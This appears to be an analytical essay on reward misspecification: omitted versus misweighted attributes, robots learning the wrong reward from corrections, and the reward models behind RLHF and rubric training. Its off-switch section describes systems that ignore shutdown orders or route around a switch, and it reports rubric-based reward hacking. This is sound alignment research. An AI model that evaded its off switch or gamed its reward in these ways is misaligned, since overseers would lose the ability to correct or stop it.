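1. Consider all the states, feasible or not, that have at least as much of every attribute as the chosen state. With two attributes, they form a quarter of the plane with its corner at the chosen state. Only that corner is feasible, because the state is on the frontier.
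2. Draw a surface that wraps closely around this region and touches the feasible set only at the corner. Give it a slight slope, so that no point on the surface has more of one attribute than another point without having less of something else.
3. Score every state by its distance from the surface in the direction in which all attributes rise equally, counting states beyond the surface as positive and states short of it as negative.

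The score rises with every attribute, so it is a tradeoff proxy. Every feasible state except the chosen one lies short of the surface and scores lower.

Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant. It buys ingredients on a budget and prepares meals. It values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. Better ingredients cost more, so higher satisfaction means fewer meals. The edge of the feasible set is a curve, and every point on it belongs to the Pareto frontier, including the end where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest. An objective can therefore always reward extra satisfaction and still lead the agent to sacrifice all of it.

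In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an incomplete proxy leads to a state that uses up the whole budget. Every such state is on the Pareto frontier, because raising any attribute without lowering another would exceed the budget. If the feasible set is bounded, the theorem implies that some tradeoff proxy leads to the same state. So in the worst case, wrong tradeoffs are at least as bad as omissions.

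The worst case may be very unlikely, though. The proxy in the proof need not be a weighted sum with the wrong weights, and its strange shape is made to fit one particular state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that harmful proxies exist. Estimating how likely such proxies are would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest that a distribution favoring simple functions is a natural candidate, but note that the estimate would then depend heavily on the language used to measure simplicity.

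Cross and colleagues also show that a harmful proxy can exist even if it disagrees with people about few states. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. If training tolerates disagreement about a quarter of the states, it could produce an agent that agrees about the first three settings but rates the collision 1. When states are continuous, a catastrophic proxy exists however small the tolerated disagreement is, because the proxy only needs to assign high value to a very narrow range of states around the worst one. Cross and colleagues call that proxy "not particularly natural".

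Optimizing a tradeoff proxy does guarantee an outcome on the Pareto frontier, which an incomplete proxy can miss. Suppose attributes a and b don't compete, so each can reach 1 regardless of the other. The feasible set is then a square whose Pareto frontier is the single corner where both are at 1, so every tradeoff proxy leads there, however bad its weights. An agent whose proxy omits b has no reason to raise it. For such attributes, any positive weight is enough, and omission is the only serious error.

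A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if some frontier state has no feasible state below it, meaning one with less of at least one attribute and no more of any other. A feasible set shaped like a rhombus has such frontier states if it is tilted at a suitable angle, but Cross and colleagues consider shapes like this unnatural. For example, the restaurant can always serve no meals and leave its customers unhappy, which is worse than anything on the frontier.

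### A circle and a triangle

Between these extremes, the shape of the feasible set determines which error is worse. Suppose true utility is 2a + b, with both attributes at zero or above. The feasible set could be a quarter circle, where a² + b² is at most 1, or a triangle, where a + b is at most 1.

| What the agent maximizes | Quarter circle: final a, b | Share of best utility | Triangle: final a, b | Share of best utility |
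|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (correct) | 0.89, 0.45 | 100% | 1, 0 | 100% |
| a + 2b (wrong weights) | 0.45, 0.89 | 80% | 0, 1 | 50% |
| b (omits a) | 0, 1 | 45% | 0, 1 | 50% |
| a (omits b) | 1, 0 | 89% | 1, 0 | 100% |

On the quarter circle, the agent goes as far as it can in the direction its weights point. The share of utility that people keep is the cosine of the angle between the true and assumed weights, drawn as arrows. The weights in a + 2b are 37 degrees from the true ones. Leaving out a gives an error of 63 degrees, and leaving out b gives one of 27 degrees. Here, leaving an attribute out is worse than giving it the wrong weight only if it puts the assumed weights at a larger angle from the true ones.

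This is why omitting b does less harm than including it with the weights in a + 2b. An agent whose weight for b is up to 2.7 times too high relative to a does at least as well as one that omits b, but above that threshold the agent that omits b does better.

On the triangle, the frontier is a straight line, so a weighted sum with unequal weights always peaks at one end of it. An error in the weights therefore matters only if it changes which weight is larger. An agent that maximizes 1.1a + b badly underestimates a but loses nothing. Changing its objective slightly, to a + 1.1b, makes it lose half of the achievable utility, exactly as much as if it left a out.

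The curvature of utility matters in the same way as the curvature of the feasible set. If each attribute in the square-root example above is measured by the square root of its share, utility becomes a weighted sum and the budget becomes part of a sphere. The cosine rule for that sphere gives the same 5 and 11 per cent losses. This rescaling moves curvature from the utility function to the feasible set without changing any outcome, so the utility lost to an error depends on the two curvatures together.

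An agent can also get the curvature wrong, and this can be as bad as an omission. In the earlier example, x + y may not exceed zero and utility is (1 − exp(−x)) + (1 − exp(−y)). The best state is (0, 0), with a utility of zero. An agent that has the right formula but weights x ten times too heavily moves to about (1.15, −1.15), where utility is −1.48. An agent that maximizes 1.01x + y includes both attributes and weights them almost equally, which is nearly correct, but its formula has no diminishing returns. Each unit moved from y to x raises its objective by 0.01, so it pushes y to its floor, as it would if its objective left y out. If that floor is −10, utility ends at about −22,000.

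### Neth's objection to subset proxies

Neth also notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is limited to subset proxies. Real proxies can fall short in other ways. If true utility is a weighted sum of x and y and nobody knows the weights, a designer may maximize x + y. Or people may care only about x, while the designer tracks y because the two seem to be correlated. Neth still considers subset proxies worth studying, because designers often leave out things they have no way to measure.

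The objection is fair for the unweighted sum. On the quarter circle above, maximizing a + b leads to 0.71 of each attribute and keeps 95 per cent of the best utility. Neither attribute ends up at its floor, so the model's first theorem would be misleading about this proxy. On the triangle, a + b is the same everywhere along the frontier, so people could keep anything from half of the best utility to all of it, depending on where the agent stops.

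The model can still apply when a proxy is only correlated with what people value. Neth points out that the proof that omitted attributes end at their floors requires the proxy to be strictly increasing in the attributes it tracks, but doesn't require true utility to be. So if people value only x, the agent maximizes only y, and both draw on the same budget, x still ends at its floor. Neth's example of such a correlation breaking down is a university department that maximizes its number of publications and floods journals with variations of the same paper, because its measure doesn't depend on whether a paper is significant or original.

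The model's narrowness therefore doesn't weaken its conclusions about omission. But because the model contains only omissions, it can't show whether leaving an attribute out is worse than giving it the wrong weight. I also find Neth's reason for keeping subset proxies more convincing than the objection. A designer with no measure of community well-being can't give it any weight, however well she understands its importance.

 

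Neth also measures these errors by the ideal proxy loss, which is the best achievable utility minus the utility where the proxy leads. Finding and maximizing true utility is worthwhile whenever the effort reduces utility by no more than this loss. On the quarter circle, leaving out a loses 1.24 and leaving out b loses 0.24, so bringing in a justifies up to five times as much effort as bringing in b. But these figures assume that the designer then gets the weights right. If she starts from a alone, measures b and ends up with a + 2b, utility falls from 2 to 1.79, even before counting the effort of measuring b. The comparison also treats both errors as permanent, although data can correct only the wrong weight.

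Neth's second measure, the actual proxy loss, compares the final state with the starting state instead of the best state, so it is negative whenever the proxy leaves people better off than they were at the start.

### Experiments

In an early comparison, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents flawed rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing model size or training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

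Four of the nine proxies had the right components but the wrong weights, and one of these led to misaligned behaviour. The other five either replaced a component with a different notion of the same goal or measured it over too narrow a range, and four of these led to misaligned behaviour. One of the five, a reward for pandemic policy, had no term for political cost, which is an omission in the sense used here.

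This result is consistent with omission being worse, but the evidence is weak. If the five failures had fallen on the nine proxies at random, the misweighted group would have had one failure or none about one time in six. Most of the proxies in the other group are substitutions, so they provide little evidence about omission in particular. The harm from a wrong weight also depends on how hard the agent optimizes. Pan and colleagues report that a misweighted reward in an Atari game did damage when agents trained for longer.

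*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tests several errors in the features of a learned reward. Bilevel reinforcement learning involves two agents, a leader that shapes the environment and a follower that adapts to it. Here the leader sets the insulation and airflow of a building with eight zones, and the follower runs the heating and cooling to maximize its own reward. The leader has no access to that reward, so it infers it from the follower's behaviour and uses the estimate to predict how the follower will respond to changes in the building.

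The leader's average returns are negative, and higher is better:

| Features of the inferred reward | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.59 |
| Interaction terms missing | −128.40 to −129.45 |
| Three weights fixed at wrong values | −129.94 |
| Two redundant features added | −131.84 |
| Five redundant features added | −130.92 |
| Three largest weights fixed at their true values | −141.43 |
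| No account taken of the follower's response | −153.21 |

Neither the missing terms nor the wrong weights did measurable harm. The first three rows differ by less than the variation between runs, and each condition had only three to five runs. The wrong weights were far off (1, 1 and 1 instead of 8, 3 and 8), but Kusaka and colleagues chose the three features that the follower's behaviour exercised least, and their method already plays down such features.

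Among the altered rewards, the largest loss came from fixing weights at their correct values, which Kusaka and colleagues attribute to the restriction on what the learner could update. In the tests with interaction terms, a leader with the follower's full true reward did even worse, with returns between −171.38 and −155.81, because the true reward made the leader's updates unstable. A more accurate reward therefore does not reliably produce a better result in this task, so the leader's return is a poor measure of how serious an error in the reward is.

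The learner also still had a feature for the temperature of each zone, so no attribute had been left out. The missing terms were products of the temperature deviations in two zones. The gap was also only in the leader's estimate of what the follower wanted. The leader's own objective was complete, so a gap could make its predictions worse without giving it the wrong goal. A direct test would remove a whole zone's temperature from the objective that a system itself maximizes, and compare the result with giving that zone a weight several times too small. The building's VIP office is an obvious candidate because it accounts for about half of the total weight on temperature in the follower's true reward.

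## What a reward-uncertain learner infers when an attribute is missing

Evidence can correct a wrong weight, which is a good reason to build systems that stay uncertain about the reward and learn it from people. But when an attribute is missing from a system's hypotheses, the same evidence can make the system almost certain of a wrong reward.

### Ten corrections to a cup

Bayes' rule updates each hypothesis in a single step:

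new probability is proportional to old probability × probability of the observed behaviour under that hypothesis

If a reward function has zero probability before an update, it has zero probability afterward, whatever the person does. A reward function that starts outside the hypothesis space therefore stays outside it. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the hypotheses inside the space share all of the probability, even if every one of them is wrong.

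Suppose a robot arm carries a cup past a woman in a low chair, and she wants it kept away from her body. She corrects the arm ten times. Eight times she pushes the cup up, away from her, and twice her hand slips and the cup goes down. The robot has no feature for distance from her body. It has only two hypotheses, "likes high" and "likes low", each with a starting probability of 0.5. Under "likes high", an upward push earns one more unit of reward than a downward push, so the noisily rational model with β = 1 gives an upward push a probability of 0.73. Under "likes low", that probability is 0.27.

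Each upward push multiplies the odds on "likes high" by about 2.7 (0.73 ÷ 0.27), and each downward push divides them by the same number. The two downward pushes cancel two of the upward ones, leaving six. The odds are therefore about 400 to 1, which makes the probability of "likes high" about 99.8 per cent.

At this point the robot carries the cup where she wants it. Then she moves to a high stool, and the cup passes below her. Raising it now brings it closer to her body, and the robot raises it. She still wants the cup away from her, so she pushes it down about eight times out of ten:

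| Corrections so far | Pushes up, down | Probability of "likes high" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 50% |
| 10 from the chair | 8, 2 | 99.8% |
| 5 more from the stool | 9, 6 | 95% |
| 10 from the stool | 10, 10 | 50% |
| 20 from the stool | 12, 18 | 0.2% |

Ten corrections return the robot to its initial beliefs. Another ten make it almost certain of "likes low", which will be wrong as soon as she returns to the chair. If she had corrected the arm 100 times from the chair, she would need about 100 corrections from the stool to undo the effect, so the extra data would only have made the error harder to reverse.

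The robot attributes the effect of distance to height because height is the only thing it measures that changes with distance. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When the person sits below the cup, the distance between them is the cup's height minus hers. Her height is constant, so a reward for distance and a reward for height rank all paths in the same order. When she sits above the cup, the distance is her height minus the cup's, so the weight on height that would match her wishes changes sign.

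Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe the same mistake on a real arm. A woman pushes the arm away from her body, the push also brings the cup nearer the table, and the robot learns to stay close to the table. The standard update rule for such corrections is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (feature total on corrected path − feature total on the robot's path)

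The weights are penalties, so any push that reduces total table distance raises the penalty on table distance, whatever the person intended. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a moving robot arm to change the cup's distance from the table or from themselves, or its tilt. They analysed the recordings as if the arm's model lacked the feature the person had tried to correct. The pushes still changed the features in the model by more than a negligible amount, so the standard rule would have changed weights that nobody meant to change.

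### The least bad hypothesis

The example follows a general pattern. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how a learner's probabilities change as data accumulate when the truth is not among its hypotheses. Under certain conditions, the probability ends up on a limited set of hypotheses, determined partly by what the prior allowed. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that even in models with infinitely many parameters, the probability gathers near the hypotheses with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the actual behaviour.

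If the woman pushes up 80 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.013 for "likes high" and 0.613 for "likes low". Each correction raises the log odds on "likes high" by the difference, 0.6, on average. Ten corrections raise them by about 6, which gives odds of 400 to 1.

Only the difference between the two divergences matters, so the robot can come to favour the better hypothesis even if it predicts her pushes badly. Suppose she pushes up only 55 per cent of the time. A coin toss predicts her pushes much better than either hypothesis, with a divergence of 0.005 compared with 0.075 for "likes high" and 0.175 for "likes low". Yet after 55 upward pushes in 100, the robot's probability for "likes high" is 99.995 per cent.

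Berk also gives an example in which the probabilities never settle. This could happen to the robot if she chose the chair or the stool at random before every correction, so that on average half of her pushes went up. Neither hypothesis would then be better than the other, but a chance surplus of six pushes in one direction would make the robot 99.8 per cent sure of one of them. After 100 corrections, the surplus is at least that large about 62 per cent of the time. The robot would usually be very confident, but over a long enough period it would keep switching between the two hypotheses.

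With enough evidence, a robot can come to favour a hypothesis that starts with a tiny prior probability, but not one that starts at zero. Suppose it has a third hypothesis, "keep away from her body", with a prior of one in a million, which predicts that 80 per cent of her pushes move the cup away from her. If she always sits in the chair, this hypothesis takes about 1,020 corrections on average to catch up with "likes high", because the two make similar predictions. If she spends half her time on the stool, it overtakes both of the others after about 50.

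Kleijn and van der Vaart assume a random sample, but a robot's beliefs affect the corrections it receives. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of its models at random, according to their current probabilities, and acts as if that model were true. In the simplest case, it has two options and two models, neither of them correct. If one model is closer to the truth under both options, the agent settles on that model from any prior that gives both models some probability. But if the data from each option support the model that recommends it, the agent eventually settles on one model, possibly the worse one. A firm can permanently adopt a bad pricing rule this way. Similarly, if a robot arm that carries cups high leads people to choose low chairs, their corrections will mostly be upward and the arm will keep carrying cups high.

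### Good predictions from wrong values

The hypothesis that predicts behaviour least badly may be far from what people value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere in it could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent, and the learner would then favour the wrong explanation. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the learner would wrongly predict that the person would carry on with the boring task.

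If a learner's hypotheses omit the person's goal, it has no serious alternative to believing that the person enjoys the task. Steinhardt and Evans show that the learner can favour this belief even when its hypotheses include the goal. They consider the objection that the details of how someone studies would reveal why they study, so the right explanation would predict those details better. They call this reasonable, but point out that linguists expected models of language with tree-structured grammar to predict the next word better than models that treat a sentence as a simple chain, and the chain models did better. The comparison is loose, since a person's detailed behaviour may contain more clues to a goal than a sentence does to its grammar, but it shows that the more faithful model can predict worse.

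In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last day. The learner assumes she is noisily rational and infers how much she values finishing. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes on day nine, its estimate returns to roughly where it began, because it now treats her whole record as noise. A learner that also allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care. As with the closed café, the hypothesis space already included the right reward. The harm could still be the same as if an attribute had been omitted, since a system acting on the day-six estimate might have cancelled the paper. The learner recovers only because it can change its estimate of how noisy she is. Bobu and colleagues apply the same idea to missing features when they infer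 β.

### How confidence ends deference

Overconfidence matters most when people try to stop the system. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. If the robot is uncertain what she wants and she is reasonably rational, it gains from letting her decide.

A simple version shows how much uncertainty it needs. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and switching off is worth 0. The robot gives +10 a probability of p, and she makes the wrong decision with probability e. The expected values are:

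- acting at once: 10p − 10(1 − p)
- letting her decide: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e

Letting her decide is better by 10 × (1 − p − e), so the robot defers only if its doubt, 1 − p, is greater than her error rate, e. After ten corrections from the chair, its doubt about "likes high" is 0.25 per cent. It would therefore let her veto a high path only if she made fewer than one mistake in 400, but in its own model she pushes the wrong way 27 per cent of the time.

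*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) observes that a robot has less incentive to let an irrational person switch it off if it is too certain of what that person wants, while a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off switch when the person is fully rational, but that with a less rational person, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

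A confident robot with the right hypothesis space helps a person when it ignores an order given by mistake. But if the hypothesis space is missing an attribute, the robot is confident only because one bad hypothesis fits better than the others, and the order it ignores may be the only sign that something is wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a system can ignore a person's orders even if it assumes that she almost never makes mistakes. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a person and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. The person knows which case she is in and gives orders, and the system assumes that she makes a mistake less than 1 per cent of the time.

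In 90 per cent of runs, the system has the right reward formula. In the other 10 per cent, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The risky action then seems better than the safe one in both cases, so the system takes it whatever she orders. In 5 per cent of runs this leads to the loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No run can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. Carey then adds an off switch and tries several ways to make it work:

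| Setup | Can the person get a positive average? |
|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey the switch | No, the faulty system ignores it |
| The switch overrides the system | Yes, 0.9 |
| The switch overrides, but the system can avoid it | No, the faulty system goes around it |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | No, the working system shuts itself down too |
| Pay for shutdown equals what the system expected to earn, and avoiding the switch has a small cost | Yes |
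| The same pay, but avoiding the switch has a small benefit | No |

The errors in Carey's examples are flipped signs, but an omission gives the same result in the first two setups. Suppose the loss of 50 is an injury to a bystander, and the faulty formula has no feature for bystanders. The formula then gives the risky action a value of 2 in both cases, compared with 1 for the safe action and 0 for shutting down. Under this formula, the human's order to take the safe action is equally unlikely in both cases, so the system learns nothing from it. Trusting her judgement more would not help, because under none of the system's hypotheses could her order mean that someone might get hurt.

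The post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* acknowledges that misspecification is a problem for this framework, but argues that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. This is a fair answer to the charge that CIRL in particular is broken, but it leaves open how much has to be right before an off switch works. A system that defers because it is uncertain needs a prior that covers everything that might matter. Carey would prefer a small, verified module that overrides the rest of the system, together with a system that has no incentive to remove that module. The table shows that removing this incentive is hard, but an override at least doesn't require anyone to have thought of the bystander.

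### Simulated robots with missing features

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how missing features affect obedience. In each round of their simulation, a person orders one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. Each action has ten features with random values, and the person's reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights drawn at random at the start. The person is noisily rational, with β = 0.5 in this report's notation (Milli and colleagues write 2, because their parameter measures noise). The robot finds the weights that make all the orders so far most probable, and takes the best action under those weights.

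Milli and colleagues measure obedience, the probability that the robot follows the person's order, and the autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns on average compared with a robot that always obeys. They prove that if the model is right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights never has a negative advantage. When the person makes mistakes, the robot earns more by sometimes disobeying. Their proof that the robot eventually learns the person's weights assumes that the prior gives those weights a probability above zero.

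When they then left features out of the robot's model, it disobeyed more than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning that people would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. When they added superfluous features, the robot was more obedient than with the right model, but its advantage stayed positive and still rose to the maximum in the long run. A wrong belief about how noisy the person is did not change this robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimated weights.

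Missing features cause disobedience because the robot can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action best. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the weights add up to a positive number, and the first is best if they add up to a negative one. The middle action is never the only best choice. Even if it were the only action that kept the cup away from the person, and she ordered it every time, the robot would have no reason to choose it.

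The robot can use its first ten orders to check for missing features. It obeys all ten, and for each one it also works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. If it has enough features, it should nearly always agree with the person, because a single order is easy to explain. If it disagrees too often, it concludes that its features are probably inadequate and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this check raised the advantage of robots with missing features and did not reduce that of robots with all of them.

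But the check can't detect a robot that lacks just one of the simulation's ten features. A robot with one feature can explain only two of ten actions, those with the highest and lowest values of that feature. A robot with nine features can explain all ten, for the same reason that three points in a plane are all corners of a triangle unless they lie on a line. The check works for robots that are missing many features, but those are probably the easiest to recognize anyway.

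Carey gives another case where the check fails. A person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the system represents both as the same action. It predicts her choice perfectly and passes the check, but when it starts to act for itself, it carries out the worse action every time. Two paths for the cup that score the same on every feature could cause the same failure.

### A broader prior

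Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few. So an obvious response to the problem is to start with every feature anyone can think of and use evidence to determine which ones matter.

The reply works in the cup example if the robot's hypotheses include distance from the body. The robot could start with equal priors on "likes high", "likes low" and "keep away from her body", each of which predicts 73 per cent of pushes correctly. After eight upward pushes in ten from the chair, "likes high" and "keep away from her body" each have a probability of 49.9 per cent. When she moves to the stool, they imply opposite paths, so the robot is uncertain at the right moment and has good reason to let her decide. About eight downward pushes in the next ten would make it nearly certain that she wants the cup away from her.

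A longer list of features needs more data, partly because more of them will fit the corrections by chance. Suppose the robot has 100 extra features that are unrelated to her wishes and go up or down at random with each push. After ten corrections, about 11 of them will match her pushes at least as well as height did, in one direction or the other. After 20 corrections, only about one will match 80 per cent or more of her pushes. The extra data needed is manageable, because the number of corrections required grows much more slowly than the number of features. But more corrections help only when the features vary independently, so if she never leaves the chair, no amount of data will separate height from distance.

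A larger hypothesis space also makes it harder to notice that something is still missing. Bobu and colleagues (2020) warn that a robot with a more expressive space will more often find a passable explanation for a correction that was about something else, and treat whatever that explanation doesn't fit as noise. The robot would then need much more human input to discover that no single hypothesis explains everything. They also warn that a robot that keeps expanding its space to fit new data may overfit to the latest corrections. The superfluous features that made Milli and colleagues' robot more obedient would also make a missing feature harder to notice, because they would help a robot that lacks one pass the check.

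Even a long list of attributes may omit one that matters. Carey argues that safe deference would require uncertainty about everything that could possibly matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible values is intractable. Engineers would have to use approximations that keep every important attribute learnable, even in circumstances nobody has foreseen. Bobu and colleagues (2018) say that any model will eventually fail to capture the motive behind some human action. They still favour richer models, and I think they are right, because the robot can learn each attribute added to the list.

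Even a learner whose hypotheses include every relevant attribute may not identify a person's values from behaviour alone. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and not value it, and both theories can predict what he does across a wide range of circumstances. A learner that gave some probability to each theory would stay uncertain and could ask him, but his answer could be wrong if he is in denial about what smoking does to him.

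## Whether neural reward models still leave attributes out

The robots discussed so far compute a short list of features that an engineer wrote by hand. Neural networks don't need one. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose between pairs of answers and a neural reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Since the reward model reads the whole text and forms its own features, one could object that omission is a problem only for hand-written features.

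The objection is right that nobody has to think of politeness for a reward model to reward it. But an attribute can still drop out in three ways:

- The model's input doesn't record it. Whether an answer helps a student may depend on her family's income, but the reward model receives only the question and the answer.
- The training comparisons never vary it separately from other qualities. If every accurate answer in the data also sounds confident, raters who want accuracy make the same choices as raters who want confidence.
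- The written scoring criteria don't mention it. Many developers now score answers against a checklist called a rubric. A rubric for a chemistry question may give points for the right test and take none away for irrelevant padding.

The reward model can't represent the student's income, because two students with different incomes who ask the same question produce identical inputs. As with the robot arm's missing feature, more data can't help. The remedy is to add income to the input.

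Accuracy is different because a large network may be able to represent it without learning to reward it. Accuracy is then an underspecified feature, meaning that the learner can represent it but the available human input doesn't determine its weight. Comparing confident wrong answers with hesitant correct ones would determine that weight. The rubric's gap is in its written formula. The language model that applies the rubric may recognize padding, but someone has to add a criterion for it.

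### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which hurts the students who need it.

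Suppose 80 per cent of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant, while the rest, low-income students, gain 20. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units. But in 80 per cent of comparisons the rater picks the answer without the grant, so that answer gets the higher score. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained 2,000 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

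The reward model instead ranks answers by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives. The result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a network that can fit any set of scores. It follows from how the scores are fitted:

1. The reward model treats raters as noisily rational, so the scores of two answers give a predicted probability that a rater picks one over the other.
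2. Training adjusts the scores until no small change improves the fit. At that point, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, apart from a correction for a penalty on extreme scores.
3. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so answers with higher actual win rates have higher scores.

This ranking can contradict both average utility and the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of users belong to one group and 40 per cent to another, and the reward model can't tell them apart:

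| Answer | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Most users prefer A to B, and A has by far the highest average utility. The reward model still ranks B first, because everyone prefers B to C. If the data did not include C, A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking normally still agrees with average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant answer causes problems because income matters far more for it than for most other answers.

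They also propose a way to detect the problem. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, and they use these scores to calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the visible text explains. They tested it on a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model had an r² of 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness half alone and 0.77 when trained on the harmlessness half alone. It had an r² of 0.53 when trained on both halves without labels showing which objective the raters had used.

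The measure therefore responded to the missing label, but it doesn't identify what is missing. A second version of the model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same data, so a designer would struggle to interpret a single value with nothing to compare it to.

The range of scores also allows answers to be scored more cautiously. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. When the second version scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, this fell to 13 per cent, and accuracy on helpfulness was only two points below the standard model's.

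*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests the effect of a missing input more cleanly, using a simulated robot that feeds a patient. When the reward model could observe the food, the robot succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. When the reward model could not observe it, the robot succeeded in only 4 per cent, because it brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts without observing the food, so the failures came from the learned reward.

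### Comparisons that fit the wrong reward

In their main experiments, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all the information it needed. A program compared pairs of robot movements using a known true reward, and a small neural network learned from 52,326 of these comparisons. Tien and colleagues then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
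|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding data, most movements approached the mouth from the front. While the spoon is in front of the face, moving it forward also brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward forward movement, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The accuracy test didn't detect this because the test movements came from the same source as the training movements. The learned reward gave the failing robot a score of 277 and the successful one 124, so poor optimization wasn't the cause.

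In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs that Tien and colleagues removed. Fast joint movement happened to correlate with high reward in the data, and the robot learned to spin its arm. Milli and colleagues found that superfluous features do little harm, but the features in their simulation took random values.

Comparisons that include spoons behind the head could correct the feeding robot, but more of the same data would not. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting new comparisons as the robot trains, though their test of this was only preliminary. They also penalized the robot for moving into situations unlike the training data, but performance got worse.

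Reward learning failed on the scratching task even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network could have computed this from its existing inputs but never learned to. The need for a hand-written feature here is some evidence against the view that neural networks have made such features unnecessary.

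*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such failures "reward confusion" and compares them with those of agents in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents could learn to run right instead of to get the coin. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that reward models for language similarly favor long answers. Rubrics are partly a response to such problems, because people can read a rubric's score criterion by criterion.

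### Rubrics with missing criteria

In rubric-based training, a language model checks an answer against each criterion in a rubric. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Developers use this method for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a rising rubric score can mislead because the judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric may leave out something important. To study the gaps in rubrics, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions with a strong judge. Three frontier models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. When given the rubric, the frontier models picked the trained model on 85.8 per cent of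 prompts. Without it, they picked the untrained model on 78.4 per cent.

On seven-point scales without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and only 8.6 per cent to checking facts or penalizing unwanted content. They suggest this is because people can list what a good answer contains much more easily than all the ways an answer can go wrong.

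Because the rubrics gave some weight to correctness, part of the decline may come from weighting attributes wrongly rather than omitting them. The evidence is also correlational, with one training run per setting and language models as judges. In science, with an equally strong training judge, overall quality fell by only 0.31 points.

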